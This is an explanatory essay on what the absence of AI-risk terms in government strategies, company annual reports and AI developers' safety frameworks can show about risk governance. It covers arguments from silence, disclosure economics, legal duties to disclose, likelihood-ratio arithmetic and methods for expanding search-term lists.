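# What missing terms in AI policy and disclosure documents show about risk governance

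## What an absent term is asked to prove

An audit for missing terms is a search of government or company documents for words about a risk, where missing words count as evidence. Researchers, regulators and campaigners run such audits on documents about artificial intelligence (AI), including national strategies, laws, annual reports and AI developers' safety policies. They reason that organisations that manage a risk usually write about it somewhere, so an organisation that has written nothing is probably not managing it.

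*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that 918 (58.8%) of the 1,561 annual reports UK listed companies published in 2025 did not mention AI risk. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) read by hand what 50 US companies had written about AI risk in their annual filings and found nothing on dangerous AI capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or help build weapons. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks they cover. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that supplied the documents, reported that AI welfare (the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient) and multi-agent risks (failures that arise when AI systems interact) were among the least covered.

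All three findings are about text, but readers often draw conclusions about conduct from them, and researchers sometimes invite this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask a question about conduct in their title and answer it using company filings, though they also warn that filings are a limited source for a company's stance on AI.

An absent term is a word or phrase that someone searched for in a document and did not find. Silence is a document's failure to discuss a subject in any words, which an absent term suggests but does not prove. Risk governance is the people, procedures, controls and records an organisation uses to find and manage a risk. In a bank that uses an AI model to decide on loans, it might consist of a manager who must approve the model, a monthly test for unequal refusal rates, a rule for switching the model off, and a log of each shutdown. Practice is what the organisation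 actually does, and the bank could do all of this without mentioning it in its annual report.

### The documents

Governments produce the most varied material. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union in full, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements. They rated the emphasis on economic development as high in all fourteen strategies and the attention to safety as low in six. Long-run concerns, such as the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies, received little attention anywhere. They also caution that strategies tend to use visionary language and may promise more than a government can carry out. A strategy can therefore mention a safeguard that the government never builds, just as it can omit one that exists.

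Large mappings usually use laws, regulations and standards. The main collection is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which CSET maintains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, AGORA covers documents that directly and substantively address AI, most of them from the United States. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents from the archive and found AI welfare in none of them and multi-agent risks in nine. Those documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, so a mention may come from a text that never bound anyone. Government agencies also publish plans for governing their own use of AI and inventories of the systems they run, which come closer to describing practice than any other government documents.

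Companies write for investors first. US public companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Item 1A of that report lists the most significant risks to the business. UK companies describe their principal risks in the strategic report, a section of the annual report. Large companies also publish sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and web pages on AI governance. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took an annual report from each company and added any other documents they could find in which it discussed AI risk or its AI governance.

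AI developers also publish safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, often called a system card, accompanies a new model and describes the tests and safeguards behind its release. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 instruments against 29 risks, giving zero when an instrument doesn't address a risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gets 2.3 on alignment and control, tied for the highest score in the whole comparison, and 0.0 on economic and systemic risks. The zero is accurate, but the framework omits economic harm because DeepMind wrote it to deal with severe harms from powerful models. The omission is poor evidence of what the company thinks or does about economic harm.

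### Turning text into data

Few auditors have time to read 684 laws or 1,561 annual reports closely, so most large audits treat text as data, turning documents into counts, scores or labels for statistical analysis. *Text as Data* (Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, 2019) reduces all such work to three steps. The researcher represents the raw text as an array of numbers, *C*, maps *C* to predicted values of an unknown outcome, *V*, and uses the predictions in further analysis.

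In an audit for missing terms, *C* might be a table of counts with a row for each company and a column for each search term. *V* is harder to choose. It could be whether the company discusses AI risk in its report, or whether it manages AI risk. A row of zeros may be a fairly good predictor that the company doesn't discuss AI risk, but a rather poor predictor that it doesn't manage it. The table is the same for either choice, but an auditor can check the first prediction by reading the report, while the second requires evidence from outside it, such as an inspection, interviews with staff or a record of incidents.

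Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the search finds, and precision is the share of the passages it finds that are relevant. If a set of filings contains 10 passages about AI risk and a search returns 12 passages, 8 of them about AI risk, then recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and precision is 8/12, or 0.67.

Recall matters more than precision for a finding of absence. If each of the two missed passages was the only one in its filing, the auditor will wrongly record two companies as silent. False hits cause the opposite error by taking a silent company off the list, but the auditor can remove them by reading the 12 results. To find a missed passage, the auditor has to read the text that the search rejected.

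### Four steps from a search result to a conclusion

An auditor who runs a search and concludes that an organisation neglects a risk has accepted four statements, each resting on the one before:

1. The term is absent from the document.
2. So the document contains no discussion of the subject.
3. So the organisation has disclosed nothing about the subject.
4. So the organisation does nothing about it.

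A search can miss a term that appears in a document, because some PDFs are images of pages with no searchable text. Jaworski and Sutton could not obtain machine-readable annual reports for 107 of the 1,469 companies on their list. They left these companies, most of them small, out of their counts. If they had counted them as not using the term, they would have done so without evidence.

A document may also discuss the subject in different words. Jaworski and Sutton's search required at least one term from a fixed list, and they note that it would miss a company that wrote about "intelligent systems" or described its own platform without calling it AI. Reading each document in full, as Iluobe and Selvan did, avoids most of this problem but takes so many hours that it is practical only for small collections.

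A subject missing from one document may be covered in another. Hung and colleagues found that only 93 of their 684 federal documents mentioned finance and insurance, a sector that a panel of 272 experts had rated extremely vulnerable to 17 of 24 AI risks. The low count does not necessarily show neglect, because their archive, AGORA, generally excludes laws that apply to everyone, and finance is heavily regulated. A law against discrimination in lending binds a bank that uses an AI model whether or not the law mentions algorithms. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the sector is badly governed, although they doubt that general rules cover every new risk. Companies may also leave a subject out of the annual report and cover it on a website. US filers have a particular reason to do so, since the 10-K need only cover risks that are material to the business or its investors,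 which may exclude harm to other people.

The last step, inferring from no disclosure that a company took no action, is the one that text supports least. Saeri and colleagues observe that a company may recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to keep a competitive advantage. Their counts offer slight evidence of this: among the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks on the researchers' list, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a listed risk. Three is a small number, and companies rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to link a measure to a particular risk, so the figures are too limited to establish how common undisclosed risk management is. Jaworski and Sutton raise another possibility, that a company takes no action because AI does not yet matter much to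 it and there is little to do.

Doubts at each step accumulate. An auditor who is 90% sure of the first statement, and 90% sure of each later one given those before it, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, and an auditor can rarely be 90% sure of the last step. The product is the probability that all four statements hold, not the probability that the organisation does nothing, because organisations also write at length about risks and then do nothing.

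### Uses that stop short of practice

Many auditors do not need the fourth statement. Some want to know what an organisation pays attention to, and text is direct evidence of that. *Text as Data in Economic Analysis* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) measures attention to a topic by the share of sentences about it in earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which executives discuss results and take questions from financial analysts. Sentences containing a word for risk or uncertainty made up less than 1.6% of the average call between 2002 and 2007, 2.2% at the height of the financial crisis in late 2008, and 2.8% at the peak during the Covid-19 pandemic.

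The measure works partly because a call lasts less than an hour, so time spent on one topic leaves less for others. Hassan and colleagues add that corporate talk is most informative when companies face consequences for misleading statements, when outsiders can compare the words with later events, and when institutions reward candour. Annual reports meet some of these conditions, since companies face legal penalties for false statements in them. But reports have no time limit, and a company can add a paragraph on AI without cutting anything else, so a short mention in a long report is weaker evidence of priority than five minutes of a call.

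Comparing subjects within the same set of documents partly avoids this problem. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, Saeri and colleagues found that 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. A general reluctance to write about AI risk cannot explain that gap, because most of these companies did write about it. They either chose to discuss discrimination over misalignment or had more reason to expect questions about it. Hung and colleagues say their own counts measure "documentary attention", and such counts can show little more than that.

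Other auditors want a list of whom to question or what to read. Before publishing, Saeri and colleagues wrote to the 178 companies they had contact details for, inviting them to correct errors or send missing documents. The messages reached 173 companies, and 16 replied. Most of the gaps therefore remain unexplained, but a regulator with the power to demand answers could use the same list to get more replies. Yelizarova (2022), in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, describes a dashboard from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and the consultancy PwC that sorted national AI policy documents by topic, so that users could decide which to read closely.

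A campaigner for disclosure rules may need only the third statement, because the complaint is about the public record itself. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledge no AI risk in public (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). They argue that outsiders cannot tell which of these companies manage their AI risks well and which do not manage them at all. If that is right, the case for a reporting rule holds whichever kind of company is more common. They cite the precedent of climate reporting, in which researchers first catalogued inconsistent voluntary reports and regulators later imposed a common format. After the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

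## Choosing documents whose silence would mean something

A bank that tests its loan model every month has little reason to describe the test in a press release, some reason to describe it in its annual report, and a strong reason to describe it to a banking supervisor who has asked about it in writing. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing from a press release that doesn't mention a test, but a reply to the supervisor that doesn't mention one is strong evidence that there is no test. Because the strength of this inference varies by document, the choice of documents largely determines what an audit can conclude.

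### When historians trust a silence

Historians use the term "argument from silence" for the inference that an event probably did not happen because a writer does not mention it. Gilbert Garraghan, who published a guide to historical method in 1946, warned that a writer may leave something out through ignorance, choice or forgetfulness. Scriptural Mormonism's blog post *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he says the argument holds only if the writer would certainly have known of the event.

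*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists three conditions for an argument from silence, which the philosopher John Lange collected from historians' handbooks in 1966. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. The second condition is hard for corporate documents to meet, because few of them are complete lists. A government agency's inventory of the AI systems it runs comes close, so a system missing from the inventory means more than a system missing from a minister's speech.

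In 2014 another philosopher, Timothy McGrew, turned such conditions into probabilities. If the event happened, the probability that historians would have a record of it today is roughly the product of three others: that the author noticed it, that an author who noticed it wrote it down, and that the record survived for historians to find. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* repeats McGrew's figures. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the product is 0.73, so there is a 27% chance of silence even though the event happened. Silence is nearly certain if the event didn't happen, so a historian who began with even odds and finds no record should be 79% sure that it didn't (1/1.27). If each probability is 0.67, the product is only 0.30, and the same historian should be less than 60% sure.

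For a company, McGrew's questions become whether the people who wrote the document knew about the practice, whether they had reason to mention it in this document, and whether the auditor's search would have found the mention. The answer to any of these can be no. The finance staff who draft a bank's annual report may never have met the team that tests the loan model, or they may think the test too minor to mention to shareholders. The count for economic harm in Google DeepMind's safety framework is zero, but the people who wrote it had no reason to mention economic harm there.

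Silence is weaker evidence when one author reports on another. Milstead's own example is a Victorian argument that the bishop Papias cannot have known the gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius did not report that Papias had mentioned them. Such a mention would reach us only if both men noticed the relevant fact, recorded it and left a record that survived, so there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.95, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the gospels from 50% to about 79%, but if each is 0.6, the probability barely changes. An auditor who concludes that a subsidiary has no AI controls because its parent company's report mentions none is making the same kind of argument, and would do better to read what the subsidiary wrote.

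Silence can still be evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if someone has looked and the evidence was more likely to turn up with the thing present than with it absent. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there covers up any tracks that appear. Corporate lawyers sometimes have the same effect. If a company's lawyers strike out every sentence about AI controls as a matter of policy, silence is equally likely whether or not the controls exist, and an auditor who knows of the policy should infer nothing from the silence.

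### Why silence should give a company away, and often doesn't

Companies gain or lose money by what they reveal, and economists have worked out what readers should infer when a company reveals nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer deciding how much of it to buy. The salesman may withhold data but may not misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. If telling the buyer costs nothing, and the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding data, the buyer should assume that the missing data are very bad. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

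Economists call the process unravelling, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. An employer will guess that a silent student has about 2.9, the mean for the rest. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their average. Once they do, the mean for the silent students falls to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. This continues until employers assume that a silent student has a 2.0. No higher guess can last, because every student above it will reveal their average and the rest will average less than the guess.

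If companies reported good AI controls the way students report good grades, an auditor could take silence as a sign of weak controls. But most of the 2025 reports that Jaworski and Sutton examined did not mention AI risk. Either most UK listed companies have very weak AI controls, or the assumptions behind that inference do not hold for them.

One assumption is that disclosure is free. Robert Verrecchia dropped it in 1983. Let disclosure cost a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, and let *T* be the lowest grade that anyone reveals. Silent students then average (2.0 + *T*)/2. A student at *T* must be indifferent between revealing the grade, which is worth *T* − 0.3, and staying silent, which is worth the average:

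*T* − 0.3 = (2.0 + *T*)/2, so *T* = 2.6.

The 30% of students below 2.6 stay silent, and employers correctly guess that they average 2.3. Silence is still bad news, but much milder than before, and employers cannot tell a silent student with a 2.5 from one with a 2.0. If speaking cost 1.0 or more, nobody would speak, and silence would carry no information.

Companies face drawbacks of this kind when they describe AI controls. Lawyers must check the text, and competitors may learn from it, as may attackers if it covers security controls. Smith notes that the effect of informing competitors depends on the news. If a company reports a success specific to it, such as lower production costs, rivals tend to retreat, so the company gains from both the success and the retreat. If it reports something good for the whole market, such as strong demand, it may attract new rivals. Alfred Wagenhofer showed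 in 1990 that, under threats like this, companies may disclose only middling results. The silent group then includes some of the best companies as well as the worst, which makes it harder to use silence to identify bad performers.

The other assumption, which Ronald Dye dropped in 1985, is that everyone knows the company has something to tell. Suppose a fifth of the students have no transcript yet and cannot prove it. Some students with low grades can now hide among them. Solving Smith's equations for the same spread of grades gives a threshold of about 2.62. Of 1,000 students, 200 have no transcript and 247 have a grade below 2.62 and keep quiet, so 45% of the silent students are hiding nothing. If half the students had no transcript, that share would be about 71%.

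Which of these models fits AI depends on what the auditor is looking for. Managers normally know whether they have a process for managing AI risk, so if they don't mention one, the likelier explanations are the cost of disclosure and a belief that nobody is interested. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company faces any serious AI risk. A quarry operator that uses AI only to transcribe meetings has little to disclose, and its silence looks the same as that of an insurer hiding a faulty pricing model. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing only companies that demonstrably use AI for something important, such as those whose reports mention AI when describing products but not when describing risks.

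The theory also assumes that what a company reveals is true. That is reasonable for a grade transcript but less so for a claim such as "we have robust AI governance", which is hard to check. Companies without a governance process can therefore make this claim as easily as companies with one, and later tests that compare companies' statements with their conduct show that some do.

Managers also volunteer bad news more often than the models predict. Smith suggests they do this to earn a reputation for candour and to avoid lawsuits for disclosing it late. Where fear of lawsuits is strong, silence can even be reassuring, since a company with a known problem would have been afraid to keep quiet.

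How readers treat silence is a separate question, which Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The last step of the unravelling argument therefore failed, because receivers didn't punish silence as they should have, which gave senders less reason to disclose.

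Investors who read annual reports may be in the same position as these receivers, because they seldom find out what a silent company was hiding. People who audit documents for missing terms tend to make the opposite mistake. They assume the worst about silent companies when disclosure is costly and many companies have nothing to disclose, although the theory does not support that assumption under those conditions.

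### Who has a duty to speak, and who checks

A duty to disclose discourages silence only if it covers the subject of the audit and someone enforces it. The table compares five kinds of document on both points. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

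| Document | What its authors must cover | Who can challenge an omission |
|---|---|---|
| US 10-K, Item 1A | Material risks to the business; no separate item on AI | SEC staff and enforcement lawyers; shareholders, in limited cases |
| UK strategic report | Principal risks and uncertainties | The Financial Reporting Council; the company's auditor, in part |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | A fixed list of topics on catastrophic risk | California's attorney general |
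| Documents under the EU AI Act and code | Tests, safeguards and serious incidents, mostly for officials' eyes | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities for high-risk systems |
| National AI strategy | Nothing in particular | Nobody with legal power |

The duty to disclose information in a 10-K depends on whether it is "material". *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces the test to the 1976 Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*. Information is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor who is deciding whether to buy, hold or sell. Later cases confirmed that no fixed percentage of revenue determines materiality, so managers have to use their judgement, and two honest companies with the same AI system may decide differently.

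Item 1A also requires companies to disclose risks, but not the controls that manage them. A bank can meet the requirement by describing the danger of a biased loan model without mentioning that it tests the model monthly. For cybersecurity, a 2023 rule requires companies to describe each year how they manage risks and which managers and directors oversee them, and to report an incident within four business days of judging it material. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to create the same two duties for AI. Until it does, a 10-K that omits AI controls breaks no specific rule. Strauss and colleagues also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, fell outside the SEC's disclosure system. Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company submits before it sells shares to the public.

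Enforcement of Item 1A mostly targets misleading statements. According to White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, the SEC has brought cases against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, and shareholders have sued on similar grounds. SEC staff also write to companies with questions about their filings. Complete silence is safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a vague sentence on AI governance is riskier than saying nothing.

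Companies do, however, have an incentive to disclose the risks themselves. The law firm White & Case describes well-drafted risk factors as a form of free liability insurance, because a company that has warned of a risk is harder to sue when the risk materialises. The firm reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Not mentioning AI risk was normal in 2023, but an auditor could now reasonably ask why a large company has passed up this protection.

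SEC disclosure rules may soon loosen. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 the SEC called for recommendations on how to cut corporate disclosure back to what reasonable investors find important. White & Case quotes SEC Chairman Paul Atkins's complaint that risk-averse companies "dump in the kitchen sink". If the SEC narrows the rules, companies will drop AI passages without changing how they manage AI, so an auditor who compares reports from before and after the change will find more omissions that don't reflect a change in practice.

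In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires the strategic report to describe a company's principal risks and uncertainties. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting, has issued non-binding guidance that these risks should be specific to the company. Auditors must check that the strategic report is consistent with the accounts, but this would rarely expose a missing passage on AI. The Council reviews a selection of reports each year and can ask a court to order a revision. But directors decide which risks are "principal", so the Council would have trouble proving that AI was one of them at most companies.

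SB 53 goes further because the legislature wrote the list of topics into the law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how they test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to safety incidents. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and justify removing it. This addresses much of the difficulty in Dye's model, because readers learn that the developer had something to disclose. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a framework omits a listed topic, an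 auditor has good evidence of a breach or of a missing practice. The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a framework that omits discrimination gives no evidence about how the developer handles it.

The EU's rules are stricter in places but leave outsiders with less to read. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them under the Act from 2 August 2026. Companies that have signed the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only as far as publication helps to manage the risk. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Strauss and colleagues note that providers must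 report serious incidents to national authorities and that users of the systems must keep logs. The Act's original timetable applied most of these duties from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so an auditor should check which duties applied on the date of each document. A gap in an AI Office file is more significant than the same gap on a company's website, because the material missing from the website may have been sent to Brussels.

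Ministers choose which subjects a national strategy covers, and they have no duty to add others. A subject's absence is therefore fair evidence that they did not consider it urgent or popular, but poor evidence of what regulators already do about it under older laws.

An auditor with legal powers doesn't need to rely on any of these documents, because it can ask a direct question that the organization then has a duty to answer. Someone who is reluctant to lie and is accused of cheating by a partner is more likely to deny it if innocent. Failing to deny the accusation is therefore more informative than never having raised the subject. For the same reason, a bank's failure to answer a supervisor's written question about its loan model is much stronger evidence than a gap in its annual report.

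### The arithmetic of 400 annual reports

To see how much a duty to disclose improves the evidence, suppose an auditor searches the annual reports of 400 companies for any description of a process for managing AI risk. Half of the companies have such a process. The reports contain no such description for 40% of the companies that have a process and 75% of those that don't. All of these rates are invented.

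The search then finds 230 silent reports: 80 from companies with a process (40% of 200) and 150 from companies without one (75% of 200). So 65% of the silent companies lack a process, compared with the 50% the auditor could have estimated before reading any reports. If the auditor publishes a list of 230 negligent companies, 80 of the entries will be wrong.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the silence contributed. It is the number of times more probable a silence is if the practice is missing than if it exists, here 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9. To use it, the auditor multiplies the odds that a company lacks a process before the search by the ratio:

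odds after the silence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the odds start out even, a company's silence makes them 1.9 to 1 that it lacks a process, which is the same 65%. Now suppose an enforced duty cuts the silence rate among companies with a process from 40% to 5%. Only 10 of those companies then stay silent, so 150 of the 160 silent companies, or 94%, lack a process, and the ratio rises from 1.9 to 15.

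| Case | Silent, with a process | Silent, without a process | Share of silent companies lacking one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 80 | 150 | 65% | 1.9 |
| Enforced duty | 10 | 150 | 94% | 15 |
| Enforced duty, but most companies without a process write something anyway | 10 | 40 | 80% | 4 |
| No duty, and 80% of companies have a process | 128 | 60 | 32% | 1.9 |

The second row rests on the optimistic assumption that a duty has no effect on companies without a process. The third row corrects this, since many of those companies would probably respond with a vague paragraph. If their silence rate fell from 75% to 20%, the ratio would be 4, and the search would find only 40 of the 200 companies that lack a process. The other 160 would look compliant until someone judged the quality of what they wrote.

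The last row keeps the original silence rates and changes only how common the process is. The ratio is still 1.9, but in this row 68% of the silent companies have a process, so an auditor who calls silent companies negligent would be wrong about twice as often as right. This is a danger in regulated industries such as banking, where older rules may have made such processes common.

McGrew's three steps could produce a silence rate of 40% among companies that have a process if report writers know of the process 90% of the time, choose to include it 75% of the time when they know, and the search finds 89% of the passages they write (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.60). A legal duty to disclose would mainly raise the 75%. Even if the law raised the first two figures to 100%, the search would still miss 11% of the companies that described a process, so the ratio of the silence rate among companies without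 a process to the rate among companies with one could not exceed about 9 (1/0.11).

Auditors rarely know any of these rates, but someone can measure them in an audit of 400 companies because, unlike the case of Papias, it covers many cases and most of the companies can still answer questions. Lange thought it hard, perhaps impossible, for historians to find such rates, because a historical event may be the only one of its kind. Duncan similarly objects that Bayes' theorem, the rule behind these calculations, yields no number until someone supplies numbers, and that in practice an expert has to estimate them.

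A survey of 100 companies would be enough to start. The auditor draws 50 at random from the 230 silent companies and 50 from the 170 that mentioned a process, and asks each for something that would exist only if the process did, such as the record of its latest model test. Suppose 33 of the silent companies and 15 of the others cannot produce this evidence. Scaled up, that is about 152 silent companies without a process (66% of 230) and 51 companies that mentioned a process but don't have one (30% of 170). About 75% of these roughly 203 companies were silent, compared with 40% of companies with a process, so silence was about 1.9 times as common among companies without one.

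With a sample this small, the 66% could be anywhere from about 53% to 79%, and the ratio from about 1.3 to 2.7. These ranges are still narrow enough to rule out a ratio of 15, so an auditor would not be justified in naming companies based on silence alone.

Refusals are a bigger problem than sample size. If only 30 of the 50 silent companies reply, and 20 of those lack a process, the share of all 50 that lack one could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the other 20. Voluntary requests can get a much lower response rate than that, as Saeri and colleagues found when they wrote to companies. A regulator, a stock exchange or a large investor could get more answers than an academic.

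Once measured, the ratio can be reused on reports that nobody has surveyed, as long as the companies face the same rules and similar incentives. A ratio from UK listed companies in 2025 would be a reasonable guide to the same market a year later, but it would not apply to 10-Ks and would need measuring again after any change in the disclosure rules.

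## Searching for terms so that "not found" is true

Likelihood ratios apply to reports that actually omit a topic, but an auditor starts with reports in which a search found nothing. To learn how much the two groups differ, the auditor takes six steps: collect the documents and log any that are missing or unreadable, draft a list of terms, expand the list, run the search, check a sample of the hits, and check a sample of the documents it rejected.

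The log starts from a list of documents that ought to exist, such as one annual report for every company on a stock exchange, rather than from the files the auditor managed to download. Each row gives the document's date, version and source, and records whether the computer could read it. A quick test is to count the words extracted from each file, since a 200-page report that yields 900 words is probably a set of scanned images. Another is to search for a word that every annual report contains, such as "auditor". If the word is missing, the extraction almost certainly failed, and the report belongs in a separate category from readable reports that don't contain the search terms. A file can pass both tests and still have smaller faults. For instance, a PDF laid out in columns may split "artificial intelligence" in two, and a search for the phrase will then miss it.

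### Drafting the list

Most people draft a list of terms by thinking of words. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how well this works. They told 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, about a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare", let them look at a sample, and asked for keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the 2010 US health insurance law. The median list had 8 words. Participants suggested 149 different words in total, but 66% of these were each suggested by only one person, and no two people wrote the same list. In a second test, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, 59% of the words were each suggested by only one person.

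The participants probably knew most of the words they left out, since almost all 149 are recognisably about Obamacare. King and colleagues explain the omissions with psychological research on memory, which finds that once people have a few items from a set in mind, they find it harder to recall the rest, although they would recognise them if shown.

The choice of list can change the result of a study. King and colleagues used each of the 43 Boston lists to select posts and scored them by how positive or negative their words were. Some lists made the public mood in the month after the bombing look very negative, while others made it look fairly positive because they picked up posts about community spirit.

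A poor list of search terms misses less in annual reports than in Twitter posts. A company that writes three pages about AI will almost certainly use one of the obvious terms, while a post has room for only a few words. A poor list is therefore most likely to miss companies that wrote only a sentence or two about AI risk, and an auditor looking for silence needs to separate those companies from the ones that wrote nothing.

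### Expanding the list

Because people recognise words better than they recall them, King and colleagues have a computer suggest words and a person choose among them. An auditor could adapt their method to AI risk as follows:

1. Split the reports into paragraphs. Put those that contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI" into a reference set and the rest into a search set, then delete the two terms from the text.
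2. Train several classifiers, which are programs that learn to tell the two sets apart by their remaining words.
3. Run the classifiers on the search set. None of its paragraphs contained the obvious terms, so a classifier that assigns one to the reference set has made a mistake. These mistakes are useful, because the paragraphs resemble AI paragraphs in everything except the terms.
4. Keep every paragraph that at least one classifier picked, and compare its words with those of the other paragraphs. A word that occurs in 5 of 10 picked paragraphs and 15 of 50 others becomes a candidate, because 50% is more than 30%.
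5. Rank the candidates by how well they separate the two groups, choose the ones that fit, and repeat.

King and colleagues tested their method for suggesting search terms on posts about the Boston bombing. Their reference set was 5,909 posts with the hashtag #bostonbombings but not the word "boston". The search set had 4,291 posts with both, mixed with 9,892 posts from before the attack that mentioned Boston for other reasons. They deleted the hashtag and the city's name from all the posts, and the method still suggested "prayforboston", "fbi", "victim" and "terrorist" for the posts about the bombing, and "celtic" and "game" for the others.

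Word embeddings are another way to expand a list. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that occur near it. Suppose that in a set of insurers' reports "AI" occurs 90 times near "data" and 30 times near "premiums", "intelligent systems" occurs 8 times near the first and 4 times near the second, and "reinsurance" occurs 10 and 90 times. Their vectors are (90, 30), (8, 4) and (10, 90). The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

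cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of vector *a*. "AI" and "intelligent systems" score 0.99, while "AI" and "reinsurance" score 0.42. The rarity of "intelligent systems" doesn't matter, because the cosine depends on the direction of a vector and not its length. Real embeddings use a few hundred numbers per word, which software learns from millions of sentences, but the auditor uses them in the same way, by asking for the nearest neighbours of each term and choosing the suitable ones.

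The auditor has to choose because words with similar neighbours can have different meanings. "Blockchain" may well be close to "AI", since companies write about both as new technologies. Neither method helps much with a term that only one company uses, such as the name of its own pricing software, so someone has to read the reports to find it. Embeddings are unreliable for rare words, and King and colleagues suggest that a word should appear in a minimum number of documents, for example five, before it can become a candidate.

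### A search of 30,000 US filings

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched the 10-Ks that US public companies filed for the years 2020 to 2024, more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. Their published list has 17 terms:

- artificial intelligence, A.I, artificial general intelligence, AGI
- machine learning, deep learning, generative
- natural language processing, NLP, speech recognition, voice assistant, chatbot
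- computer vision, image recognition, deepfake
- recommendation system, recommender system

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in which a full stop matches any single character. Copying "A.I" into such a search unchanged would match "API", a common software abbreviation, and miss "AI". They evidently avoided this, since they list "AI" among their search terms and found very few false hits. For repeating the search, their published code is a safer starting point than the printed list.

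The search returned over 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences. The share of companies that mentioned AI anywhere in the 10-K rose from 13% for 2020 to 51% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. The share that mentioned it in Item 1A, the risk factors section, rose from 4% to 43%, and the share that mentioned it in the business description rose from 12% to nearly 25%.

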